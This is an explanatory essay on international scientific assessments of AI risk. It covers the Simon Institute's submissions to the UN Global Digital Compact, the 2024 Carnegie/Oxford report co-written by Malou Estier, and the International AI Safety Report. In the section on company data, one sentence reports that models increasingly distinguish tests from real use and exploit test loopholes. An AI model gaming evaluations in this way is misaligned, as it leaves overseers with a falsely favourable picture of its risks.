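# Malou Estier and International Scientific Assessments of AI Risk

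## Malou Estier, the Simon Institute and the Global Digital Compact

Malou Estier is a specialist in international law and AI policy who worked on United Nations negotiations at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva. Estier wrote *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* with 23 others, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) published it on 27 August with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper is about who should tell the world's governments what researchers know about the dangers of AI, and how often. When it came out, UN member states were in the last weeks of negotiating the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they committed to a scientific panel on AI.

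*Malou Estier*, a staff page of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists a bachelor's degree in international relations from Geneva and a master of laws in public international law from Utrecht. In 2024, Estier analysed UN processes as a Law and Policy Associate at the Simon Institute. LawAI describes the post as policy advisor and says Estier gave recommendations for international negotiations on AI governance and organised workshops for UN missions and diplomats. Estier has since become a Program Associate at LawAI, where they work on EU research fellowships and on field-building, which means drawing new people into a young area of research.

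The Simon Institute put its own name on its main submission to the compact, without naming any staff members. Estier probably had some part in the later work on the compact, given her job, but the arguments below are the institute's.

### The institute and the idea of a scientific assessment

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded the institute in 2021. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) presented it to the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with where money and effort do the most good. The founders intended the institute's website for international policymakers. The institute is named after Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who studied how people and organisations make decisions, and Giving What We Can's *Simon Institute* describes it as building on his vision of "future-oriented policymaking". Its early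 funders had similar concerns about the long-term future. By July 2022, the Future Fund had given it $820,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund over $380,000, according to EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*.

The institute first worked on global catastrophic risks of every kind, then narrowed its focus to AI in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Much of its AI work has been teaching. It ran a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva and courses for missions in New York, in English and French, along with live demonstrations of AI systems and sessions on compute governance (steering AI by controlling the chips it runs on). Few missions can spare a diplomat to follow AI research, so such a briefing may provide most of what a delegate knows about the technology when a negotiation begins.

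A scientific assessment is meant to meet the same need on a larger scale. In an assessment, experts weigh and summarise existing research for policymakers, without doing new experiments. The best-known examples come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years and a cycle at IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, at three. The long cycles allow extensive review of drafts, which is a large part of why the finished reports are taken seriously. For AI, cycles this long are a serious drawback, because several generations of models can come and go in three years.

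Assessors usually try to be policy-relevant without being prescriptive. For example, a panel is being policy-relevant when it reports that a certain model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, states how sure the testers are, and estimates how much a particular safeguard reduces that help. Saying "Governments should forbid the release of such models" is prescriptive, because it also depends on how much risk is worth accepting for which benefits, and a microbiologist has no special standing to decide that. This restraint also helps diplomatically, since a government can accept a finding without accepting the policy its rivals would base on it. The boundary is not perfectly clean, because somebody has to choose which risks the panel studies first, and that choice already skews the debate.

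If the experts don't say what should be done, another body has to decide. Much of what the Simon Institute wanted from the Global Digital Compact relates to this need.

### The first submissions

The compact goes back to the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020, when member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the Secretary-General then proposed a compact in the 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. Before drafting began, the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology invited written contributions from governments, companies and civil society.

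The institute held three workshops and read what other organisations had submitted by the end of January 2023, so that its own contribution would add something they had left out. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models* focuses on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them. More computing power brings new abilities, but nobody can predict which ones, and even the engineers cannot explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

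The institute concluded from this that people who worry about bias, surveillance and misinformation could back the same remedies as people who worry about losing control of AI, although the two groups tend to form separate camps. It held that these harms share two causes, a lack of accountability among developers and a lack of interpretability tools (methods for seeing what goes on inside a model). This is a shrewd argument to bring to the UN, where a proposal needs support from many delegations, but it works better for some harms than for others. If a government uses AI to watch its citizens, the system may be doing exactly what the government wants, and better interpretability would not help the people being watched.

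The institute asked for four things:

- a programme to build AI expertise in the UN, with scholarships for experts from low- and middle-income countries and with specialists hired to forecast AI's abilities and harms;
- an international forum for organisations that audit AI systems, on the model of the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency;
- public sharing of AI incidents in a common format, and protection for whistleblowers;
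- safety standards that can work together across countries with different values.

The institute complained that the UN lacked expertise on the technical drivers of AI's risks, but it did not include a climate-style panel among these proposals. It also wanted citizens' assemblies to work alongside a UN board of AI experts, arguing that everyone will be affected by AI and should have a say.

The request for a panel appeared that spring in Future of Life Institute's *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023), which gathered the views of 41 people from 25 organisations, including the Simon Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, DeepMind and the OECD. Participants submitted 224 ideas during March 2023, cast 458 votes on them and ended with an hour-long call. One proposal was for the UN to create a body similar to the IPCC to analyse the most important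 challenges of AI and generate consensus on them. Another was for states to agree on procedures for autonomous weapons and consider a ban on "non-human control over nuclear weapon launches". Participants could answer anonymously, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wrote up the results, so the document shows that an IPCC for AI had support among the participants by early 2023 but not how the Simon Institute voted.

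### The zero draft and the institute's four requests

Two ambassadors, Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna-Karin Eneström of Sweden, led the negotiations. In April 2024 they circulated a zero draft, the UN's term for a first full text, and presented it to member states and other interested parties in informal consultations, which Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* summarises. A first revision followed in May, and the negotiators had reached a fourth by late summer, according to Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact*, a hostile commentary on the text. Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* reports that close observers feared almost to the end that the compact would fail. Member states adopted it in September 2024.

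The institute answered the zero draft with a seven-page response. Sebastian Schmidt (2024) summarised the response that same month in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. He called his summary "imperfect", and it gives the institute's demands without much of the reasoning. The institute liked that the draft was ambitious and precise, with four new bodies or mechanisms rather than only principles, and that it made use of existing institutions. It also named four things that were missing.

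It first wanted an acknowledgement that AI is not a single technology. If states distinguished narrow AI from advanced AI, they could let narrow tools, such as one that recognises crop disease from a photograph, spread freely to farmers in poor countries while placing the most capable general systems under safety rules. The distinction appeals to diplomats because it lets safety and access to AI advance together, but it is harder to draw than it looks. The 2024 report that Estier co-wrote counts specialised systems as advanced if they outperform people at specific tasks, with good reason, since a model that only designs proteins is narrow but may still be dangerous. Member states did not include the distinction in any form in the adopted text of the UN's *Global Digital Compact*. They treated AI as one category, often as one item among "emerging technologies".

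The institute also asked states to agree on red lines, thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. Scientists can provide relevant evidence by measuring how close a system comes to a threshold, but calling the threshold unacceptable is prescriptive. That is a political decision, and without it a panel has nothing to measure against. The usual objection is that tests of AI systems are immature, so a red line fixed in a treaty-like text may soon prove misplaced. States avoided this problem by setting no red lines. They promised "effective human oversight" and cooperation capable of anticipating and monitoring new risks, and they limited the whole compact to the non-military domain. That limit excluded the 2023 consultation's proposals on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch, which were perhaps the easiest red lines to state.

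Another request was for recognition of what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain, including metals for hardware and the labour of people who label training data. A country that supplies part of what AI is made from can claim a share in governing it as its due, rather than asking for a favour as a mere recipient of help. The compact does mention supply chains, but in a general promise to keep those for digital products "stable and resilient". States wrote about developing countries mostly as recipients of finance, training and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", although they acknowledged the need to tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power. Financing was a key point of discussion throughout the negotiations, according to *Global Digital Compact* (2025) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

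Finally, the institute criticised the draft for omitting where and how the international community would make decisions about AI. Others had a similar concern. In *A New Era In Digital Governance*, Wainaina and Marani recall that after the zero draft appeared, they urged governments to address fragmentation and critical gaps in digital governance, particularly for AI. This request came closest to being met. Alongside the scientific panel, states agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN, which gives every government a place to discuss the panel's findings. But the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the resulting arrangements "mostly powerless", though able to set agendas if states implement them well.

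By this count, the institute got part of one request and little of the other three. Even where the text moved closer to what the institute wanted, its influence is hard to judge because hundreds of others, including China and Microsoft, had also contributed.

The treatment of the institute's requests also fits a wider pattern. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports critics' complaints that each revision made the text vaguer to keep everyone's support, and a comparison of the zero draft with the adopted text supports them. The zero draft, which Digital Watch reprinted, said entry-level broadband should cost less than 2 percent of the average income of the poorest 40 percent of a population and have a minimum speed of 10 megabits per second. The adopted text says the cost should be "accessible to the widest section of the population" and the speed "sufficient".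 A target of basic digital skills for 80 percent of people became coverage for "as many as possible". A plan for a new UN advisory service on digital human rights was reduced to an acknowledgement of work that the UN's human rights office was already doing with voluntary funds.

The language on risk, by contrast, became stronger. The opening of the zero draft mentioned the "misuse and missed use" of technology. In the opening of the final text, governments recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". This falls well short of a red line, but risks that are not fully known are a good reason to commission an assessment.

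### What the UN advisory body recommended

A second UN process ran alongside the compact. In October 2023 the Secretary-General appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI to develop options for international governance. Its interim report of December 2023 set out five guiding principles and seven functions for institutions, which Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* found too general to be useful without further work. One of the functions, as listed in eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, was to regularly assess the state of AI and where it is heading. The advisory body then opened the report to public comment.

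In September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body recommended an independent international scientific panel in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The panel's members would serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, identifying where scientists agree and where more research is needed. The panel would also publish shorter digests on areas where AI could serve development, and special reports on new risks as they emerged. The advisory body kept the panel separate from a proposed policy dialogue among governments, so that the experts would establish a common understanding and the governments would look for common ground. The report represents a majority consensus, and no member of the advisory body had to endorse every point in it.

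*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (American Enterprise Institute, 2025) traces the compact's panel and dialogue to these recommendations. But the zero draft already provided for a scientific panel in April, five months before the advisory body finished, so the two processes were influencing each other. By the time of the final report, there was little dispute that there would be a panel.

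In the compact, states agreed that the panel should be independent and multidisciplinary, have balanced geographical representation, and produce evidence-based assessments of AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. They left its terms of reference and the way of appointing its members to further negotiations, which ended only with a General Assembly resolution on 26 August 2025. They also did not settle in the compact how much say governments should have over the panel's conclusions, or whether one panel could be both broad enough for every member state and fast enough for the technology. Estier and the other authors had taken up both questions in the 2024 report, a few weeks before the compact was adopted.

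## The 2024 report's case for a UN assessment modelled on the climate panel

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024 under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie and Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, led the writing and listed their names in random order. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) also credit Jon Bateman and Robert Trager with a large part in convening the workshop. Four of the 24 authors worked at the Simon Institute: Estier, the founders Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer, and Belinda Cleeland, who directed its policy work. People outside the group cannot tell which ideas were Estier's, because the workshop's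 comments are unattributed and the authors warn that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

### Why one body cannot do the whole job

Pouget and colleagues first describe an ideal assessment. At least once a year, experts would publish a rigorous review of all the important aspects of AI, using current data and consulting academics, companies and civil society around the world. Governments would then accept the findings. Pouget and colleagues think each of these goals is hard to achieve, and that a single process could hardly achieve them all because progress on one means giving up some of another.

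A panel that studied only the dangers of the most advanced systems could work quickly and in depth. But many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and they might well ignore a report that dealt only with risk. The 2024 report puts China and France in this group, along with low-income countries. Adding benefits and economic development would bring these governments in, but it would also give delegates more to disagree about, and Britain and the United States might then complain that the panel was diluting the discussion of risk. The guess about the United States was soon out of date. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, recalls that Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. If anything, that strengthens the case for a broad scope,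 since a panel that studied only risk would now have one more powerful government to win over.

Choosing sources is just as difficult. Official scientific reports have mostly relied on peer-reviewed papers and government data. Peer review catches errors, but AI researchers often publish important work without it, and companies hold much of the newest data on what their models can do and how people use them. A panel that accepts only reviewed papers will therefore tend to describe old systems. If it asks the companies for data, it depends on firms that have commercial and legal reasons to be careful about what they share. Checking all this material, in many formats and languages, also takes time and skilled staff.

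The report also considers how closely governments should be involved in the drafting. Scientists working alone can be quick and blunt, but governments can easily dismiss work they took no part in. Including officials in the drafting gives them a stake in the result, but also a chance to bargain over the wording. According to the report, the danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for instance when a panel has to say how likely a future scenario is. The report mentions the accusation that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

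From this, the authors conclude that two or more bodies should share the work. The trade-offs are real, but they count more against a single document than against a single organisation. One body could publish a fast technical report and a negotiated report under different rules. The authors concede that the UN could conceivably do this, but they expect that the political work would compromise the technical work and the result would be a muddle. That is a plausible view of how large organisations behave, but it doesn't show that one organisation can't do both.

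### A report that governments help to write

The first recommendation gives the UN the task it is best placed to do, bringing the world's governments together. Scientists and officials would jointly write a report, over a cycle of several years, on the benefits of AI as well as the risks. States would negotiate the exact topics. The authors suggest that states favour issues that most need international coordination and avoid repeating the work of other international bodies. Separate working groups could take different subjects, so that a country with little AI industry would still find something useful in the report.

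Pouget and colleagues value the negotiation itself as well as governments' assent to the findings, because the officials who take part will carry what they learned into other international meetings and into policy at home. *Governmental Approval*, by De Pryck, describes a similar effect in the IPCC, where approving the summaries makes member states active participants and gives them ownership of the content. But Pouget and colleagues admit that the IPCC process demands significant investment and expertise from the states that take part, and the missions that the Simon Institute was briefing on AI had little of either to spare. A small delegation could attend the whole negotiation and still gain little ownership of the result.

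The recommendation also departed from the drafts of the Global Digital Compact that diplomats were considering. Those drafts proposed annual assessments, while the report recommended that the UN take several years and leave the yearly work to a separate report on advanced AI. The authors worried that a purely technical panel inside the UN might dilute what it said about risk and would also lose the legitimacy that comes from involving every member state.

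### The models from climate, biodiversity and radiation

To see how a UN assessment of AI risk might work, the authors looked at the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, and UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation.

| | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | Governments help to define the questions | Member states help to set the aims, scope and outline | Governments commission reports |
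| Who approves the text | Representatives of 195 states approve the summary line by line | Member states approve the summary, usually in less detail | Governments review drafts but do not approve them |
| What sources count | Peer-reviewed research | Peer-reviewed research, reports by governments and non-profits, indigenous and local knowledge | Includes data that governments provide |
| How long it takes | Five to seven years | About three years | No figure in the 2024 report |

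Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary, then meet to approve it line by line, but they accept the full report without going through it that way, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024). Bommasani says the scientists can also veto any change that misrepresents the evidence. A government can therefore delay a sentence or get it softened, but it can't make the scientists endorse a false one.

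The IPBES rules on sources look well suited to AI, where much important research appears outside peer-reviewed journals. IPBES also sets up working groups when there is demand for them and dissolves them afterwards, while the IPCC's are fixed. Pouget and colleagues think this flexibility made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and cite a 2019 review that suggested it should do more to feed its work into policy.

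UNSCEAR gives governments the smallest role. The General Assembly appoints the committee and passes resolutions acknowledging its reports, which gives them authority without governments negotiating the wording. The authors thought this would suit AI less well because AI changes fast, affects every country and is closely tied to money and security. Radiation science is fairly stable, and the committee has only 31 member countries and stays away from economic benefits and safety standards.

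The point about money and security is a good one, because a government is unlikely to defer to a committee in which it had no say when its country could lose an industry or a military advantage as a result of a finding. But if the evidence on AI changes every few months, that seems to be a reason to have fewer governments approve the text, since each of them can delay it. The 2024 report partly accepts this, because it says the UN could use an UNSCEAR-style approach to host the faster report on advanced AI, if it had to.

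### What a cycle of several years would mean

If the UN had begun an IPCC-length cycle of five to seven years when the report came out in August 2024, it would finish between August 2029 and August 2031. The panel would have to stop taking in new research some time before that so that scientists and governments could review the drafts.

The range of five to seven years fits the IPCC's recent history but not its early years. According to Carbon Brief's April 2026 *Q&A* on the dispute over the IPCC's timetable, the first cycle took 21 months, from November 1988 to August 1990. Each later cycle took longer than the one before, and the sixth lasted seven years and five months, partly because of the pandemic and an unusually large number of reports. At the pace of the first cycle, a UN panel on AI that began in August 2024 would have reported in May 2026. So governments can take part in a scientific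 assessment without it taking most of a decade, at least while the institution is young. The 2024 report could have proposed a quick first assessment and let later cycles run longer if necessary.

The 2024 report addressed the problem of speed by relying on the separate annual report to keep governments up to date in the meantime. The slower assessment would then be valuable mainly for the agreement behind it, so its value depends largely on whether governments can still reach one.

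### Whether governments can still agree

Pouget and colleagues recommended the IPCC model despite their doubts, which they covered in two sentences. They wrote that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious in practice, that similar efforts had failed to gain the same traction, that the IPCC had struggled with growing politicisation, and that intergovernmental institutions were increasingly gridlocked.

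Events in the two years since have supported those doubts. The IPCC's seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments have still not agreed when to publish its three main reports. In earlier cycles they settled the timetable within two years. In October 2026 they met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree on one for the sixth time in a row. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a budget either, and that the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks. When the session resumed online, they approved a 2027 budget on 4 December but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the IPCC's group on physical science, said the organisation could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

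Many governments want all three IPCC reports in time for a UN review of climate action that ends in late 2028. Others, most vocally India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions to come later, arguing that poorer countries need more time to do research and review drafts. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. Outsiders find it hard to tell obstruction from legitimate concern, and a UN panel on AI would have the same problem. A government that disliked a report's likely conclusions could ask for more time on behalf of countries that really do need it. A year's delay would also do more damage in AI than in climate science.

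In another case, governments could not agree on the text itself. Since 1997, the UN Environment Programme has published a large scientific outlook on the environment, in recent times about every five years. Governments negotiate its summary line by line and must approve it by consensus. In late October 2025, they spent five days on the latest summary and, for the first time, failed to agree. eNCA's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* reports that the programme's director told AFP the integrity of the report was not in doubt. The scientists' work therefore stood, but without the summary that was supposed to show that governments accepted it.

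This doesn't entirely undermine the recommendation. Skea said in April that the dispute had not held up the scientific work, and IPCC authors kept drafting throughout. But the 2024 report favoured involving member states chiefly for the political agreement that would follow, and these bodies have found such agreement hard to produce.

### Approval by two-thirds

One of the people who convened the 2024 workshop soon helped to design a different kind of panel, which would keep governments involved but finish a report every year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative posted the proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), in May 2025, while states were negotiating the rules of the UN panel.

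In this design, a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government writes the annual report. It draws on four working groups on AI's capabilities and risks, its impacts, access to it, and its uses for development. The draft then goes to a council of 40 member states, which the General Assembly elects for three-year terms. Any state on the council can record its dissent in a footnote. The council needs a two-thirds majority to change the text, or to approve the whole report if it cannot reach consensus.

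If all 40 states vote, it takes 27 votes to change a sentence or approve the report. Fourteen states could therefore block the report, whereas under the IPCC's consensus rule a single determined government can stall a summary. Morse and colleagues would also let the working groups publish preliminary reports twice a year without the council's approval, so a deadlock would not keep the evidence from the public. They defend the voting rule by pointing to the General Assembly, which decides its most important questions by a two-thirds majority, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board has 35 member states.

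If it worked, this would undercut Pouget and colleagues' premise in the 2024 report that involving governments necessarily makes an assessment slow. Much of the delay comes from requiring every government to agree. The voting rule has drawbacks, though. Most UN members would have no seat on the council at any given time, and a state that lost a vote could point to its footnote and disown the finding. More seriously, 27 governments could overrule the experts on a question of fact, which the scientists' veto prevents in the IPCC. A better version would let the council attach its objections to the report but not change the findings.

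### Agreement among the scientists

Rishi Bommasani, then at Stanford, raised a different problem in an October 2025 paper, written before the UN panel existed. Bommasani knew of no established process for forming a scientific consensus on AI policy. Many researchers produce evidence, and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but Bommasani treats agreeing on what the evidence means as a separate task.

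The distinction matters because a summary can be accurate and still leave experts as divided as before. Bommasani notes that some experts claim AI will displace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. The IPCC deals with disagreement by having its scientists meet repeatedly and argue, without voting. If they still cannot agree, they state their uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to set levels of probability. Much of the arguing is over by the time governments see the summary. The 2024 report discusses at length how governments would accept a text but has very little on how the scientists would agree on one. If governments negotiate over a question that still divides the experts, each can pick the expert it likes, and they will probably settle on a vague sentence.

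Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should take on the task. It drew over 16,000 people in 2024 and could run a standing working group, debates, and surveys of what researchers believe. Bommasani admits that the conference depends heavily on industry money. It also doesn't include governments, so it could supply at most the scientific half of what the 2024 authors wanted. Critics of the IPCC say that pushing for consensus leads its authors to settle on the expected outcomes, for which they can agree on numbers, and play down the extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a panel that reported only what everyone accepted would say least about the dangers that worried many of the 2024 authors.

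Bommasani also argues in a footnote that duplication does little harm when people are gathering evidence but can damage a consensus, because separate groups may reach different views. Under the plan for two reports, a government could cite whichever suited it if the UN's report and the annual report on advanced AI disagreed about a risk. The 2024 report says the two should stay in close touch, but it also warns against pressure to harmonise their findings and proposes no way to settle a conflict between them.

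## The 2024 report's case for a separate annual report on advanced AI

The yearly report that Pouget and colleagues wanted alongside the UN's already existed in an early form. This was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, later renamed the International AI Safety Report. The UK government commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, to review the science on the most capable AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired it. An interim version came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul.

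Britain's AI Safety Institute, which supplied the secretariat, said the IPCC inspired the report, but the report gave governments far less power than the IPCC does. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated an adviser, who could comment on drafts and record a dissent. The UK government's rules gave Bengio the final decision on the text and barred the writers from recommending policies. No government could delay the text, which helps to explain how the writers finished in six months.

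Pouget and colleagues thought the interim version was the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of these risks. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, had helped to write it, so their praise was not entirely independent. But Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) praised it just as warmly, though it also urged the organisers to include more countries and disciplines.

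The 2024 report lists four limits:

- The writers covered only general-purpose AI and left out tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already had large effects on society.
- They covered only risks. The Irish adviser dissented, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative".
- Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK set the procedures by itself.
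- The writers relied on published sources. They had no way to use classified or company data, or to hear from the public.

Pouget and colleagues wanted to change who took part and what evidence the writers could use. Their second recommendation keeps the narrow scope and the focus on risk, because the UN's slower report would cover everything else.

### An annual report under scientists' control

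The second recommendation is a report on the risks of advanced AI, published at least once a year. An international group of independent academics would control the text, and governments would have a small role, such as endorsing the list of questions. The writers would check a wider range of material than before and decide for themselves what was good enough to use.

Independence matters most for forecasts, where officials would be most tempted to bargain over the wording. Independent writers can publish several scenarios and say how likely they think each one is.

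Later figures support the case for a yearly report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A government that relied on the previous edition would have underestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of three, and one that relied on a five-year assessment would have underestimated it by much more.

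### The three possible hosts

The International AI Safety Report had a one-year mandate and depended on one government. Pouget and colleagues wanted an international organisation to take over the secretariat, with long-term funding and a lasting mandate. They judged three candidate hosts on whether they had the money, contacts and experience for the job (competence), could draw on many governments and companies without being captured by any of them (independence), could keep working when their members or funders were in conflict (robustness), and could bring in a broad and diverse group of countries (global inclusiveness).

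| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The scores are relative, and the authors offered them only as a starting point for closer study.

Ten countries and the EU had committed to setting up the network, which would have linked the government institutes that test advanced AI. The British and American institutes had attracted strong technical staff and had close contact with the companies, but most of the others barely existed. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has long published yearly expert reports such as its *Economic Outlook*. It generally needs all its members to agree, though, so a dispute could hold up the work. The International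 Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations from around the world, would have needed new money, and companies might have taken it less seriously than a government-backed body.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a post on the OECD's AI website that autumn, summed up the comparison by saying there was "no obvious candidate", which is a fair reading of the table. Pouget and colleagues also required the host to draw in, "as an absolute minimum", the countries most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI, a condition the scores don't show. They therefore considered China's inclusion crucial.

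The network does badly on this condition. China had no institute at the time, and the authors did not know whether the existing members would welcome one. The OECD does little better. It counts China as a "Key Partner", but China is not a member of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD had recently absorbed. The authors thought it unlikely that China could join the work as an equal. They did not raise this doubt about the International Science Council.

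If the condition is a minimum, it favours the science council more than the authors acknowledged. The council's main weakness is a lack of money, which governments could fix more easily than they could admit China to a group of allies. The authors described a working example, the council's Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. Its 46 member countries pay for it and send delegates to set its direction, while scientists do the work. Countries with smaller research programmes can join as non-voting members. But governments have been slow to act on the committee's findings. They have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

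The arrangement that the authors wanted to replace also met the condition. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, as updated in July 2025, includes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Britain could invite both countries without needing approval from an organisation's members. The UK-led process had less formal legitimacy than the OECD, but it included both of the leading AI powers.

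### Why the authors did not choose the UN

Pouget and colleagues did not recommend the UN, although it would satisfy the minimum condition more easily than any of the three candidates. They doubted it could match a specialised body's technical depth, since it would have to spread its resources over many other AI issues. It also lacked a secretariat with the British institute's knowledge, which they thought would be hard to recreate inside the UN. They also worried that a political report would compromise a technical one.

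Even so, they wrote that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option. They gave no detailed reason. Presumably they thought a report in which every country had a stake would be worth more than a sharper one that much of the world could ignore. But this fallback is close to something they warned against elsewhere, a purely technical UN panel that might say less about risk and still not win governments over. Their case for two reports is therefore stronger than their advice for producing only one, and they offered little guidance on how to design a single report.

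### Getting data from companies

The report's writers would need information that companies keep private, whoever hosted the report. According to the post on the OECD's website, industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and academia produced 15, and a review of the major developers found that they published almost nothing about their models' effects.

Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect data from companies and pass it on to scientists. The data might include test results, model usage figures, and harms the company has observed. The intermediary would remove or combine sensitive details before publishing anything. AI safety institutes seemed well placed to do this, although companies might be more guarded with one that also regulates them, as the EU's AI Office does. One participant in the July workshop reported real interest from industry.

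An intermediary can protect a company's secrets, but it can't make the company disclose unfavourable results. The 2024 report therefore pointed to existing proposals for reporting requirements, and for safe harbour rules that would shield a company from some legal consequences of what it discloses. The requirements seem more important, because without them scientists would get data mostly from companies with good results, and readers could not check the combined figures for themselves. A newer problem is that test results may be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, and that they exploit loopholes in tests, so a company could share every test result honestly and still give scientists too favourable a picture.

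### Ties between the two reports

The third recommendation is about coordinating the annual report with the UN's report. In an agreement with the host, the UN could formally request the annual report each year and explain how it would use it. The two sides could also give each other observer status or membership, share advisers, hold joint events and meet regularly. The UN would gain technical depth, and the annual report would gain standing with governments that had no part in writing it.

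The 2024 report argues that neither the annual report nor the UN's report should wait for the other. If the annual report needed the UN's consent before it came out, a dispute at the UN could delay it by a year. The 2024 report also advises the UN not to rely on the annual report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that felt left out of the annual report might then reject the UN's report as well. This advice is sensible, although it means paying two groups of experts to do some of the same work.

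Pouget and colleagues argue that a good enough report can have influence without a formal agreement behind it. Their example is the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the UK government. The UN had no formal role in the review but drew on it in its own work, and they think both the UN and the review gained credibility as a result. The example also weakens their argument for an international host, because the review came from one government. But it was a single study, and a government can lose interest in a report it has to pay for every year.

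### The editions of 2025 and 2026

Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit in February. About 100 experts contributed, and the OECD had joined the bodies that nominated advisers. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither governments nor companies influenced the content, and Britain would provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The government said in its press release that discussions under the Global Digital Compact and in the network of safety institutes would inform the choice of home.

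Publication then became more frequent than once a year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had two shorter updates during 2025, the second in November. The second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

That edition comes close to the division of labour proposed in the 2024 report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it to risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities", partly to complement the new UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, so the OECD contributed without becoming the host.

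Some of the people overlapped too. Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the 2024 report, belonged to the writing group, as did Rishi Bommasani. LawAI, where their co-author Matthijs Maas was a senior research fellow in 2024, was one of the organisations that reviewed the draft. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His leading role in both bodies could make it harder for them to disagree.

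The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 of the 30 countries represented the previous July, including China but not the United States. American officials had commented on earlier drafts, but their government declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or to international agreements in general.

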